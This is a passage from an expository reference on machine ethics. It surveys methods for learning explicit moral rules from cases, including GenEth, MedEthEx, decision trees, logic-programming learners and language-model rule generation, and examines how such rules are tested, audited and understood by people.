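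Public datasets may flatter a language model, because it may have seen them in training. Knauer and colleagues found signs that at least one model had partly memorised 62% of theirs. Two of the 15 datasets were private medical records, which rules this out, and these are the more interesting results:

| Median F1 score | Knee injury (34 patients) | Pain after trauma (82 patients with a known outcome) |
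|---|---|---|
| Optimal trees trained on data | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| o1-preview | 0.49 | 0.62 |

On the knee data, the best trained tree used only the patient's height. The best tree from GPT-4o used the thickness and composition of the knee cartilage and whether doctors had judged the knee stable. With about 23 patients to learn from, the trained tree had apparently fit a chance pattern in the sample, much as the harm-first tree did in the refusal dilemma. But each test used only about 11 patients, so the size of GPT-4o's advantage is very uncertain.

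Prior knowledge can also be wrong. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet's trees were used to identify the party of US House members from their votes, their median balanced accuracy was 0.10. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on each party, so guessing would give about 0.5. Swapping the two party labels in a tree that scores 0.10 would raise its score to 0.90, so the model had probably chosen useful questions but assigned the parties the wrong way round. A few labelled cases would expose an error like this, even though they are far too few to learn the tree from.

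Carrasco, Urrutia and Abeliuk (2025), in *Zero-Shot Decision Tree Construction via Large Language Models*, also work without training data but stay closer to the usual procedure by following CART. A language model estimates the probabilities that a learner would normally calculate from data, and the method uses them to compute the Gini index for each split. They report that the resulting trees are competitive with trees trained on data. For the refusal dilemma, a person could inspect each estimate, such as how often "accept" is right when a refusal is fully autonomous.

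#### Rules written by a model and tested by Prolog

Language models can also do the guessing stage of ILP. Gandarela de Souza, Carvalho and Freitas (2025), in *Inductive Learning of Logical Theories with LLMs*, asked models to write rules in Prolog. A Prolog interpreter tested the rules. The model then received its score and the examples it had got wrong, and tried again, up to four times. The 105 datasets were artificial, with about 60 facts each and predicates called p1 or p2, so the models could not use knowledge of the world to find the rules.

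The larger models' F1 scores differed from Popper's by about 0.25 on average, and the models did best relative to Popper when the data contained more errors. None of them beat Popper on rules that form a simple chain, where each conclusion feeds into the next. On one class of more complex rules, GPT-4o's score fell from 0.75 to 0.22 as the noise setting rose from 0.1 to 0.3. Extra attempts did not reliably help, and the researchers saw no significant gain after the third.

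More recent models do much better, at least on clean data. *ALBI* (Benterki, Vain and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model in place of Popper's hypothesis generator. In each round, the model proposes three candidate rules, Prolog tests them, and the model receives feedback on whether its best candidate was too general or too specific. On 30 standard tasks with error-free data, Popper and all three language models found a rule that fit every example.

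| System | Average rounds | Average rounds with meaningless names | Average time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popper | 6.8 | not tested | 82 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.7 | 2.6 | 334 |
| GPT 5.4 Pro | 1.4 | 1.9 | 1,632 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 398 |

The third column comes from a test in which Benterki and colleagues replaced every predicate name with a label such as p1. The models still solved all 30 tasks but needed more rounds. Names help a model find the right rule sooner, but it can work from the structure of the examples alone. The tasks come from Popper's published collection, so they may have been in the models' training data, and renaming the predicates removes only part of any advantage from that.

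One task shows both the value and the danger of relying on a model's prior knowledge. The goal was to learn the rules of Andersen's points-to analysis, a standard method for finding which memory locations each variable in a program may refer to. The task had no negative examples, so the tests could not detect a rule that was too general. Popper's solution fit the examples through coincidental patterns and would fail on larger programs. Gemini wrote the four correct textbook rules on its first attempt. GPT 5.4 Pro also had a correct rule, but when the system prompted it for a shorter version, it simplified the rule into a wrong one that passed every test.

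When several rules fit the examples equally well, the one a model picks depends on how it tends to generalise, which may resemble how people do. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) reports four experiments on learning logical rules from examples. Some models reached human-level accuracy, and a model reproduced the way people learn such rules better than the best earlier Bayesian accounts did. A model like this might favour the rule a person would find natural, which gives some reason to expect the rule to be readable but no reason to think it is morally right.

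None of these experiments used moral cases. In the refusal dilemma, a language model given the names "autonomy" and "severe harm" would probably not propose accepting a refusal because the harm is severe. But if the model wrote the whole rule, that rule would also settle the two open cases based on the model's training text, and the ethicists might never notice that they hadn't decided those cases themselves. It would be safer to ask the model only whether each feature counts for or against accepting a refusal. An ethicist could then check the three short statements it gives before the learner uses them.

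## Systems built on learned rules and how they were tested

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, designed the program GenEth so that an ethicist has to confirm whether each feature counts for or against an action. They also compared the program's verdicts with the answers of five ethicists.

### How GenEth builds a principle

Anderson and Anderson describe a GenEth session with an ethicist about the medication reminder system, which can notify an overseer when a patient refuses medication. In the first case, the patient will be harmed without the medication, and the ethicist enters "notify" as the right action. Because not notifying leads to harm, GenEth infers a duty to minimise harm, which the ethicist confirms.

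In the second case, the medication would only make the patient a little more comfortable, and the right action is not to notify. This time the right action lacks a benefit the other action has, so GenEth infers a duty to minimise benefit. The ethicist rejects this, and the program switches to a duty to maximise benefit. Now no duty favours the right action. GenEth requires at least one in every case, so it prompts for another feature, and the ethicist adds respect for the patient's autonomy.

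Without the ethicist's correction, the program would have based its learning on a duty to give patients as little benefit as possible. One case is not enough to determine whether a feature is a reason for the verdict or a reason against it that another reason outweighs.

The two remaining cases lead to the wider range for benefit and the interaction feature described earlier. The final rule, learned from four cases and four features, is to notify the overseer if silence would cause harm, if the patient would lose a considerable benefit, or if the patient does not respond at all, and otherwise to respect the refusal.

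GenEth also guides the choice of cases by requesting ones in which the opposite action is right and ones about duties that the current principle does not use. This is less precise than looking for a case on which all the remaining rules give different answers, because GenEth keeps only one principle at a time.

### Six driving cases

In their 2014 conference paper, Anderson and Anderson applied GenEth to a car that can take control from its driver. They used six training cases and five features: preventing collisions, staying in the lane, respecting the driver's autonomy, keeping to the speed limit and preventing imminent harm to people. The table gives the duty differentials for the right action.

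| Situation | Take control? | Collision | Lane | Autonomy | Speed | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The driver avoids an object by moving into a clear lane | No | 0 | 0 | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| The driver keeps drifting out of the lane, with nothing ahead | Yes | 0 | +2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| The driver is speeding to get a passenger to hospital | No | 0 | 0 | +2 | −2 | +2 |
| The driver brakes for a bale of hay with another vehicle close behind | Yes | +1 | 0 | −2 | 0 | +4 |
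| The driver is far over the speed limit for no apparent reason | Yes | 0 | 0 | −2 | +4 | 0 |
| A person is in front of the car and the driver has not begun to brake | Yes | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 | +2 |

The learned principle has five clauses. One action is preferable to the other if it meets any of these conditions:

- It is better at keeping the car in its lane.
- It is better at preventing a collision.
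- It is better at preventing imminent harm to people.
- It is better at keeping to the speed limit, and at most one level worse at preventing harm.
- It is at most one level worse on each of lane, autonomy, speed and harm.

The clauses GenEth learns depend partly on the order in which its features are listed. The hay case involves a much larger difference in harm than in collisions, but after four cases GenEth had learned a clause about collisions and none about harm. Either clause would have fit the cases, and GenEth probably learned the collision clause first because collisions come first in its list. It added a harm clause only when the case of the person in front of the car required one.

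Anderson and Anderson accept that so few cases cannot cover everything such a car should do. One gap appears when a driver leaves the lane to avoid a child and taking control would steer the car back towards the child. Under the harm clause, leaving the driver in control is preferable. The lane clause has no condition about harm, so under that clause taking control is preferable. Each action is therefore preferable to the other, and the principle ranks them as equal.

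The same paper contains a rare comparison of ILP and decision trees on moral cases. Anderson and Anderson report that a tree trained on the six driving cases covers fewer untrained cases than GenEth's principle and is harder to understand, whichever measure is used to choose its questions. But covering more cases is an advantage only if the verdicts are right, and the lane clause, which covers the case of the child, supports hitting the child.

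### The ethical Turing test

To evaluate GenEth, Anderson and Anderson adapted Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by comparing its answers with a person's. In their version, an ethicist and the machine face the same dilemma, and the machine passes if enough of its answers match. They wrote 28 multiple-choice questions from four domains:

- medication reminders
- the refusal dilemma used throughout this reference
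- search and rescue
- assisted driving

Of the 28 questions, 17 repeated GenEth's training cases and 11 were new. One of the new driving questions was about a driver only mildly over the speed limit. If mild speeding counts as one level, as speeding does in the hospital case, the published clauses require the car to take control.

Five ethicists each judged all 28 dilemmas, giving 140 answers. GenEth's verdicts matched 123 of them, or 88%. All five ethicists agreed with GenEth on 17 dilemmas, and a majority agreed with it on the other 11.

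Both the panel and the questions make the 88% agreement rate look better than it is. One of the five ethicists was the project's own and agreed with GenEth every time. The other four agreed with it on 95 of 112 answers, or 85%, with individual rates from 75% to 89%. Some questions used training cases, whose verdicts GenEth had already learned. Agreement on those cases shows whether outside ethicists accept the labels, but it is little evidence of how well a rule generalises. The totals only show that the four outside ethicists agreed with GenEth on between 61% and 100% of their answers about new cases.

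The refusal dilemma produced the most disagreement. Anderson and Anderson regard this as a minor problem, since people are less likely to hand such a sensitive decision to a machine. But they first tried the method in medicine partly because biomedical ethicists tend to agree. If even five ethicists disagree about this dilemma, undisputed training cases may be harder to find than the Andersons hoped.

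They expect rewording the questions to bring out the ethical features would raise the agreement rate. It might, but it would also make the test easier, because the ethicist would learn from the wording which features matter. The test would then no longer show whether GenEth's features are the right ones.

### From medication reminders to a care robot

The principle that MedEthEx learned also became the basis for work on robots. EthEl, an eldercare system, used the same three duties to decide when to remind a patient about medication and when to notify an overseer. Unlike an advisory program, a robot has to act all the time, often with more than two options.

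*Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*, by Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, describes a robot that uses a learned principle to choose among several actions. The principle compares two actions at a time, so a program can use it to sort any number of them. The robot then performs the action ranked first.

In the design shown by Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2017), in *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems*, the robot repeats four steps:

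1. It turns sensor readings into perceptions, which are statements that are either true or false. Examples are that it is time for a reminder, that the robot has given the reminder, and that the patient has refused.
2. From the perceptions, it works out how far each possible action would satisfy or violate each duty. The result is a table called the action matrix.
3. It sorts the actions using the learned principle.
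4. It carries out the preferred action.

*A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2018) describes running a design called a value-driven agent both in simulation and on a physical robot. The paper's diagram connects the agent to NAOqi, the software that runs the small humanoid robot Nao.

The robot learns only the principle used in the third step. The agent's formal definition takes the action matrices as given, so people still have to decide how harmful a missed pill is.

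Sorting actions also requires more of a principle than choosing between two fixed actions. For example, a robot using the rule that GenEth learned for reminders might have two ways to remind a patient, identical except that one does slightly more good. The rule's last clause allows a small loss of benefit, so it makes each way preferable to the other. The robot would treat them as equal and might choose the worse one. The training cases didn't expose this fault because they only compared notifying with not notifying.

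### Customer service and care homes

*Learning Answer Set Programming Rules For Ethical Machines*, by Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi at Italian universities, describes a program that learns from plain facts about a situation instead of scores. The three researchers doubt that anyone can measure the importance of a duty on a scale from −2 to 2. Their first domain was customer service, where companies have codes of ethics with principles such as honesty and confidentiality but few rules for applying them. They aimed to help managers monitor staff, and eventually to build ethical chatbots.

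In their main example, a customer asks about a product, and the employee replies that it is environmentally friendly, which is irrelevant to the question. A human judge labels the reply unethical because it uses a sensitive slogan to attract the customer. The training set contains this reply and four others that have no content, only names such as "xxx". Three of the five are unethical. From these the program learned one rule:

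```
unethical(V) :- sensitiveSlogan(V), not relevant(V), answer(V).
```

In English, an answer is unethical if it uses a sensitive slogan that is not relevant.

The learner, XHAIL, produces ASP rules in three steps. It first identifies the verdicts that need an explanation, which here are the three unethical answers. For each one, it builds a very specific clause, much as Progol does. It then deletes as many conditions and clauses as it can while the remaining rule still fits all the examples.

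The published rule has more conditions than it needs to separate the examples. All three unethical answers use a sensitive slogan and are irrelevant, while both acceptable answers are relevant and contain no slogan, so either condition alone would be enough. The combined rule may well be the most sensible, but the examples include no relevant answers with a slogan and no irrelevant answers without one. Similarly, the four training cases of the refusal dilemma don't show whether the rule should depend on autonomy or severe harm.

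With two more stories, XHAIL learned two more rules. One prohibits giving a client's information to another client who is not authorised to have it, and the other prohibits saying bad things about a competitor, even if they are true. The whole run took 9.4 seconds on a laptop, compared with 1.7 seconds for the first story alone, but the search in the third step took 160 times as long, rising from 0.055 to 8.8 seconds. Dyoub and colleagues acknowledge that XHAIL scales poorly, partly because it has to start again from all the examples whenever a new one is added.

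*Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming* (Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, 2019) uses ILED, a learner that revises its rules one case at a time. The first case is an unsupported claim that a product is a healthy way to lose weight. From this case alone, ILED learns that every answer is unethical. The second case is an acceptable answer backed by evidence, so ILED narrows the rule to answers without supporting evidence. The third is a message that the customer will become fat without the product, which exploits emotions and spreads a false belief. The fourth exploits emotions without spreading a false belief, and the trainer labels it acceptable. ILED then adds a clause that prohibits spreading false beliefs.

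The paper lists manipulating customers through fear or sadness among the practices the chatbot should learn to avoid, but a rule that fits the fourth case's label cannot prohibit exploiting emotions as such. Either the label is wrong or "exploits emotions" is too broad a description, and the learner cannot determine which.

The group extended the approach to care homes in *Care Robots Learning Rules of Ethical Behavior* (Dyoub, Costantini and Letteri, 2022), which tells two stories about an imaginary robot, Hal, and his human teacher, Robin. In the first, a resident, Carla, asks Hal to fetch insulin from another resident, Dave. Robin explains that this would harm Dave if he is diabetic. The program learns from six labelled observations that taking insulin from a person is unethical unless the robot knows that the person is not diabetic.

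This is a good use of negation as failure, because missing information makes the robot more cautious. But the rule has no condition about how urgently Carla needs the insulin or whether Dave agrees to give it up, so Hal could take insulin without asking from any resident known not to be diabetic.

In the second story, Dave wants to go to the bar for coffee during the COVID-19 pandemic. Six more observations produce the rule that taking a resident out is unethical if the resident has tested positive. Hal later applies the rule to another resident, who wants to go to the gym. The rule would also stop Hal from leading an infected resident out of a burning building, because none of the six observations involves a fire.

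These papers show that the method can produce readable rules, but they don't measure how often the rules are right. The customer service rules come from a handful of invented cases, and both 2019 papers leave testing on real chats to future work. The care robot exists only in the two stories, which provide 12 observations in total and no separate test cases. Dyoub and colleagues call the shortage of training examples one of their main challenges and plan to collect many ethical scenarios.

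Systems that avoid scores also depend on moral judgement, because somebody has to decide whether a slogan is "sensitive" or a remark is "relevant". Much of the learned rule's ethical content is in those two words.

### Is expert intuition a good enough source?

GenEth and the value-driven agent learn from ethicists' judgements. Hooker and Kim, in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, argue that such judgements cannot justify an ethical principle. They agree with the Andersons that a machine should follow principles and respect people's dignity, but they want to derive the principles by argument.

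Hooker and Kim point out that an intuition is not an argument. Experiments have found that people's moral intuitions shift with morally irrelevant details of the situation, and Hooker and Kim see no good evidence that ethicists do better. Their support for the claim about ethicists is indirect, since they cite a review by Schwitzgebel and Rust of whether ethicists behave in line with their beliefs, and admit in a footnote that it does not cover studies of ethicists' intuitions. They also find it odd to rely on human intuition in a field that partly aims to reduce human error.

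#### The reminder case without intuition

Hooker and Kim's main example is a patient who refuses a medication that would provide only a little comfort. The Andersons label this case "don't notify", on the grounds that notifying would violate the patient's autonomy. Hooker and Kim looked for a justification in the book by Buchanan and Brock that the Andersons rely on, but found only Buchanan and Brock's expert opinion.

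They start instead from the idea that people act for reasons. Every action therefore belongs to an action plan of the form "if these reasons apply, do this". Reasons that justify an action for one person must justify it for anyone in the same position. From this they derive three requirements:

- Generalisation: the agent can rationally believe that the reasons for the action would still hold if everyone with those reasons acted the same way. Stealing a watch because the shop is unguarded fails, because shops would introduce guards if everybody did it.
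- Joint autonomy: the plan does not interfere with other people's coherent action plans.
- Utility: the agent can rationally believe that no other ethical action would do more good.

Two plans interfere only if their conditions can hold at the same time and one action blocks the other. If I pull you back from an empty road you have decided to cross, I violate your autonomy. I don't violate it if a car is coming that you haven't noticed, because you planned to cross only when the road was clear.

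By this definition, notifying the overseer does not violate the patient's autonomy. The patient's wish that nobody tell the overseer is a preference, not an action plan, and notifying does not stop the patient from doing anything. Hooker and Kim also assume that notifying does slightly more good, so their utility requirement seems to make it the right action, which is the opposite of the Andersons' label.

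They go on to change the case so that a notification costs the patient some privileges, such as being allowed to go out. Now informed consent matters. Their rule for the machine, followed by the two plans that a patient might have, is:

```
Machine:   consented and not took_medication      → notify
Patient 1: took_medication and wants_privilege    → use_privilege
Patient 2: not consented and not took_medication
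           and wants_privilege                    → use_privilege
```

The machine's rule cannot interfere with either plan, because its conditions contradict the first plan's on whether the patient has taken the medication and the second plan's on whether the patient has consented. If the programmer removed "consented" from the machine's rule, the rule could apply at the same time as the second plan, and the machine would violate the patient's autonomy. The consent must be genuine, so the patient must understand the consequences and have realistic alternatives.

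The Andersons' description of the case does not account for informed consent, because it has no feature for what the patient agreed to beforehand. An ethicist using GenEth could add one, but she would have to think of it herself, because the program only prompts her for a missing feature without suggesting what it should be.

However, Hooker and Kim's own definition of autonomy is narrow. Many people would think that passing on a competent patient's medical decision without permission wrongs the patient even if it has no practical effect. Their method also requires human judgement. A programmer has to identify the agent's true reasons and decide what it is rational to believe, and Hooker and Kim leave "interference" undefined because they consider it clear enough. They present these as factual questions, but the second case about crossing the road is persuasive largely because the reader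 already feels that the rescue is acceptable.

They raise another objection to the numerical scores. Suppose a company gives false evidence that sends an innocent manager to prison, and 10,000 shareholders benefit. They argue that to prevent this, the system would have to score the violation of her autonomy at −10,001, whereas −2 would be enough with one shareholder. The objection holds against a system that adds up scores, but not against MedEthEx or GenEth, whose clauses set a separate lower bound on each duty and can protect autonomy whatever the benefit to others. However, each medical training case concerns a single patient, so the learned principle has no basis for deciding the manager's case.

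#### The Andersons' defence

Anderson and Anderson argued in 2014 that ethicists agree about many particular dilemmas, and that people are more likely to agree on how machines should treat us than on how we should treat one another. They hold that a machine should not make decisions on which ethicists disagree. In those cases, GenEth can help locate the disagreement, which may be about which features are relevant, the degree to which they are present in the case, or their relative importance.

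Hooker and Kim reply that a machine cannot always avoid making a decision. If a reminder system does nothing when a patient refuses, the effect is the same as a decision not to notify. This seems right for a machine already in use, but people can still choose not to use machines in areas where such cases are common.

Reflective equilibrium offers a stronger defence of the Andersons' method. Scientists also start from fallible observations and correct some of them when they conflict with a good theory. Similarly, a principle that fits many cases could give ethicists a reason to change their minds about one of them. GenEth allows this, since a user faced with two conflicting cases can revise a verdict instead of adding a feature. In the published session on reminders, though, the ethicist resolves each conflict by adding a feature or widening a range, and keeps all four original verdicts. If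 ethicists always change the principle to fit their verdicts, it cannot correct a mistaken intuition. Even a principle they have adjusted carefully may reflect a mistake they all share.

### Learning from public opinion

*An approach for combining ethical principles with public opinion* (Awad, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) suggests letting the public decide when experts remain divided. Experts would choose the features and write the dilemmas, the public would judge them, and ILP would turn the majority's verdicts into a policy.

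Their example of deadlock is the German government's ethics commission on automated driving. In one of its rules, the commission prohibits any trade-off between victims, then immediately states that programming cars to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable".

Awad and colleagues tested the method on 16 dilemmas from the Moral Machine, a website that asked visitors whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable crash. In one, the car can continue and kill two men who are crossing legally, or swerve and kill a woman who is crossing illegally. The dilemmas vary the number of people, their sex and whether they are crossing legally, and half involve children instead of adults. The learner scores each action on six duties, which are to maximise the number of people, females, males, adults, children and law-abiding pedestrians spared.

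About 1,200 people had given roughly 15,500 answers to these dilemmas. They were mostly men in their twenties or thirties who had been to college, and the researchers recommend a nationally representative sample for any real policy. The majority answer to each dilemma became its label.

The majority spared the people crossing legally in all 16 dilemmas, including eight in which this meant two deaths instead of one, so a single condition on legality is enough to fit every verdict. But the published principle has two clauses with additional conditions about women, men and children. It therefore gives no preference between sparing one adult who crosses legally and two children who cross illegally. None of the 16 dilemmas set adults against children, so this gap comes from the learner rather than the public.

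Awad and colleagues used a different algorithm, Find-S, to produce a policy that people could read. It starts with the most demanding clause possible and relaxes it until it covers every positive example. They interpret the result as favouring actions that do better on legality, but the calculation in the 2020 preprint is wrong. Its table uses invented verdicts from an earlier demonstration instead of the majority's verdicts. The resulting clause also covers at least one negative example, although Awad and colleagues claim that it covers none. In the dilemma about the two men and the woman, the clause makes each action preferable to the other.

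Repeating the Find-S calculation by hand with the majority's verdicts does produce a sensible clause. It favours the action that scores at least three points better on legality, as long as that action causes at most one extra death overall and at most one extra death of an adult or child. This agrees with the researchers' summary of the data, "spare the legal over the illegal".

Awad and colleagues did not set any dilemmas aside to test the learned principle. They applied it to one invented situation with three possible actions, where it selected the action that spared the only person obeying the law. This shows that the principle can be used for more than two actions, but not that the public would agree with its verdicts in new situations. Even if the public did agree, that would not settle whether obeying traffic rules should decide who lives. This is partly why they keep experts in charge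 of the features, since a majority can be biased or impose its interests on a minority. They admit that the choice of features is often debatable and can strongly influence the result.

### Use outside the laboratory

None of these systems appears to have entered routine use in a hospital, care home, company or car. *Should Artificial Intelligence be used to support clinical ethical decision-making?* (Benzinger, Ursin and colleagues, 2023) reviews 44 publications on AI support for clinical ethics and reports that MedEthEx "never passed the testing stage". Of the five newer tools it lists, only METHAD existed as a working program, and that was a proof of concept.

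The value-driven agent went furthest towards practical use because it controlled a physical robot. That shows the software can run on real hardware, but not that it makes good decisions about patients over months of care. Anderson and Anderson also released GenEth as free software for Mac computers, so others could have used it to develop their own principles.

The newest project on the Andersons' website, Machine Ethics, dates from 2022. Recent research that describes clinical dilemmas in terms of duties has partly shifted to language models. The VALUEPRISM benchmark, for example, measures which principles existing models favour and does not learn a rule for them to follow.

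## What can be audited in a learned rule

Before anyone relies on an explicit rule, an auditor can read it, prove that it never ranks each of two actions above the other, and trace a verdict to its source. The auditor can also correct one clause and list the verdicts that change. MedEthEx's principle for the refusal dilemma is small enough for an auditor to do all of this by hand.

### Reading the rule

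In its formal version, the cancer clause requires nonmaleficence ≥ 1 and autonomy ≥ −2. A clinician could not guess what −2 means, and an auditor needs the scoring scale to interpret it. The only lower score on the scale is −3, for challenging a fully autonomous refusal, so the bound means that the refusal is not fully autonomous. Anderson and Anderson's GenEth program makes clauses easier to read by translating each one into text and displaying it on its own tab.

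The antibiotic clause accepts a fully autonomous refusal however much harm follows, and it has no condition about who would be harmed. If a woman in labour makes a fully autonomous decision to refuse a caesarean, the principle gives the same verdict whether she endangers only herself or also the baby. Meier criticised ChatGPT for treating those two situations as equivalent, and MedEthEx's principle has the same gap because all its training cases are about risks to the patient. But anyone who reads the clause can quickly find the gap and restrict the program to refusals that endanger nobody else.

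### Proving that it never prefers both actions

Conflicts between clauses are harder to spot by reading, because each clause can look sensible alone. Anderson and Anderson show how a conflict arises with a single duty. The right action's differential is +2, so swapping the two actions gives an example with −2. The learner raises the lower bound from −2 to −1, which excludes the swapped example, and stops. If two new actions are equal on the duty, the differential is 0 in both directions. This is above the bound, so the rule makes each action preferable to the other. Raising the bound to 1 removes the conflict.

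More generally, two clauses can support opposite actions only if their lower bounds add up to zero or less on every duty. If one action's differential on a duty is d, the other action's is −d. If one clause requires d ≥ L and the other, applied to the opposite action, requires −d ≥ M, both can hold only if L + M ≤ 0.

MedEthEx's four clauses make ten pairings, counting each clause with itself. The antibiotic clause requires autonomy ≥ 3, and no other clause has a bound on autonomy below −2, so the sum is always positive and this clause never conflicts with any other. Four pairings fail the test:

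| Clauses | When they support opposite actions | Why this cannot happen in the refusal dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Virus and virus | Autonomy differs by at most 1 | Autonomy always differs by 2 or 3 |
| Virus and cancer | Nonmaleficence differs by exactly 1 | Nonmaleficence differs by 0, 2 or 4 |
| Virus and facial growth | Beneficence differs by exactly 3 | Beneficence differs by 0, 2 or 4 |
| Cancer and facial growth | One action is better on nonmaleficence, the other much better on beneficence | Neither duty ever favours accepting |

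This proves that the principle never prefers both actions in the refusal dilemma. These four pairings also account for all 151 contradictions in the full grid of 729 differentials.

The proof depends on the scoring scale as well as the rule. When a patient refuses stitches because of severe pain, trying again to persuade him scores +1 for preventing some harm, but a scorer might reasonably enter 0, since a second conversation may not change his mind. The two actions then differ by exactly 1 on nonmaleficence. The virus clause supports accepting his refusal and the cancer clause supports trying again, so the principle ranks each action above the other.

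Each case reaches exactly one leaf of a decision tree, so a tree always passes this check, and passing is no evidence that its verdicts are right. The harm-first tree, for example, gives the wrong verdict in 7 of the 18 cases.

### Tracing a verdict to a case

When the stitches patient's case is scored in the usual way, only the cancer clause supports trying again, and the program learned that clause from the man who refused chemotherapy. An auditor can ask whether the two patients are alike in the ways that matter. Both have impaired autonomy and face some harm, but the cancer patient would also lose some benefit and is mistaken about his illness. The stitches patient knows about his wound and risks a mild infection. These differences make the precedent weaker than the program's confident recommendation suggests.

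GenEth stores cases, features and duties in a database that records the links between them, and a user can display every case that a clause covers. Anderson and Anderson propose using these cases, and where they came from, to justify what a machine does.

A list of the cases a clause covers does not show every case that shaped it. The cancer clause covers only one of the four training cases, but its bounds come from two others. It requires nonmaleficence of at least 1 because of the virus case, and autonomy of at least −2 because of the antibiotic case. If the ethicists changed their judgment of the virus case, the reason for the nonmaleficence bound would disappear. A full trace should therefore include the negative examples that stopped the learner from loosening the clause.

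In 4 of the 18 cases, two clauses support the verdict. If a confused patient would suffer severe harm and also lose a significant benefit, both the cancer clause and the facial growth clause support trying again, so finding a fault in one of them does not show that the verdict lacks support.

Explanations of neural networks are less exact. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (Hildt, 2025) describes a project in which researchers trained three networks to detect Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. They explained the results with LIME, which fits a simpler model around a single prediction. The brain areas that LIME marked as important overlapped only partly across the networks. LIME approximates a network's behaviour, so its explanation may not match how the network reached its answer.

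### Correcting one clause

If the ethicists decide that the worker should accept the stitches patient's refusal, an obvious correction is to raise the cancer clause's bound on nonmaleficence from 1 to 3, so that only severe harm counts. This edit changes the results for two of the 18 cases: the stitches patient and the cancer patient no longer get a verdict. The cancer patient's verdict was one of the four the principle had to reproduce, so the edit is wrong, and the ethicists can find this out by running all 18 cases before the program advises anyone.

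Changing only the stitches verdict takes three edits:

- Add "beneficence ≥ 1" to the cancer clause, so that it covers patients who would suffer harm and also lose some benefit.
- Add a clause with nonmaleficence ≥ 3 and autonomy ≥ −2, for severe harm without any lost benefit.
- Add a clause with nonmaleficence ≥ −3, beneficence ≥ −1 and autonomy ≥ −1, which accepts the stitches patient's refusal.

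The correction expands the principle from four clauses to six. In the decision tree, the same correction replaces one leaf with two tests and can affect only the six cases that reach that leaf, so trees are easier to correct safely.

A list of changed verdicts also helps when someone moves a rule to a new setting. In GenEth's session on medication reminders, Anderson and Anderson arrived at a three-clause principle that they describe as equivalent to MedEthEx's for that dilemma. It has no antibiotic clause, which is unnecessary there because the reminder dilemma has no separate level for a fully autonomous refusal. On the 18 refusal cases, however, its verdict differs from MedEthEx's in seven, all of them fully autonomous refusals. They include the case of the antibiotic patient, whom the doctor would now have to challenge.

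### Transparency and the freedom to change norms

In their 2014 handbook chapter *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky argue that a program that takes over a social role also takes on its social requirements. They imagine a bank that uses an algorithm to recommend which mortgage applications to approve. The algorithm isn't given applicants' race, yet approvals for black applicants keep falling. If the algorithm is a complicated neural network, or was produced by a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and selects candidate programs, finding out why may be nearly impossible. An auditor inspecting a decision tree might discover that it uses applicants' past addresses in poor areas.

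They also want AI algorithms in general to be predictable to the people they govern, and compare this with *stare decisis*, the legal principle that judges should follow precedent. People can plan their lives and write contracts only if they know how courts will decide. A decision tree always gives the same verdict for the same scores, but retraining can produce a very different tree. To keep verdicts predictable over time, someone therefore has to check which ones change with each new version and tell the people affected.

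Chris Santos-Lang instead defends neural networks and genetic algorithms. He argues that the norms of any age must be free to change, including transparency and predictability. He also argues that people are less vulnerable than machines to criminal hackers partly because they naturally fail to live up to these two norms fully.

The point about change seems weak against learned rules, since ethicists can add a case and learn the rule again. An explicit rule even makes it easier to see which norm has changed. The point about hackers is stronger. A relative who wants a patient to refuse treatment, and knows from the refusal principle that a fully autonomous refusal settles the matter, can coach the patient to tell the nurse that he understands the risks, is in no pain and is under no pressure. But opaque systems can be manipulated too. Bostrom and Yudkowsky themselves want algorithms to resist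 manipulation, and give the example of a luggage scanner that fails to recognise a pistol when a certain shape lies next to it.

They also raise a problem that transparency alone does not solve. Officials may use a program's apparently impartial judgement to avoid blame, and anyone who overrides it risks personal blame if the override goes wrong. A nurse may see that the cancer clause fits the stitches patient badly and still find it safer to follow the recommendation.

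### Do people understand learned rules?

Few researchers have tested the claim by Dyoub and colleagues that people find logic rules easy to understand. In *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018) used the strongest of the computer scientist Donald Michie's criteria for machine learning. A system meets it if people taught the system's rule do better than people who studied only the examples. Muggleton and colleagues disguised the relation "grandparent" as a fictitious chemistry problem. Participants could not learn the relation from examples, but they applied it correctly when given the rule that an ILP system had learned.

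An earlier experiment in the same paper tested what makes a rule understandable. The 78 participants were cognitive science students who had all taken a Prolog course. They saw rules for four family relations, each given the meaningless name "p", answered seven questions about each, and tried to work out what "p" meant.

| Relation | Students who named it correctly | Average score out of 7 with a correct name | With an incorrect name |
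|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 28 | 6.68 | 5.15 |
| Grandparent | 50 | 6.56 | 5.04 |
| Great-grandparent | 54 | 6.76 | 5.78 |
| Ancestor | 32 | 5.75 | 3.08 |

Students who recognised the concept used the rule better, although stronger students may have been better at both tasks. Shorter rules did not reliably produce higher scores. An extra concept equivalent to "parent" shortened the great-grandparent rule from eight clauses to three, but it raised scores in only one condition, and only with marginal significance (p = 0.09). The ancestor rule was short but produced the lowest scores, probably because it is recursive, meaning that it refers to itself.

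MedEthEx's rule isn't recursive, and its terms are familiar to clinicians. Familiar terms may also mislead a doctor if she reads "autonomy" in her own sense instead of as the scoring scale defines it.

The format of a learned rule also affects how easily people understand it. Muggleton and colleagues cite a survey in which people rated decision trees as easier to understand than rules, and an experiment in which people worked faster and more accurately with tables than with the other formats tested. For 18 cases, a table of verdicts may be the best explanation.

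#### When explanations make people worse

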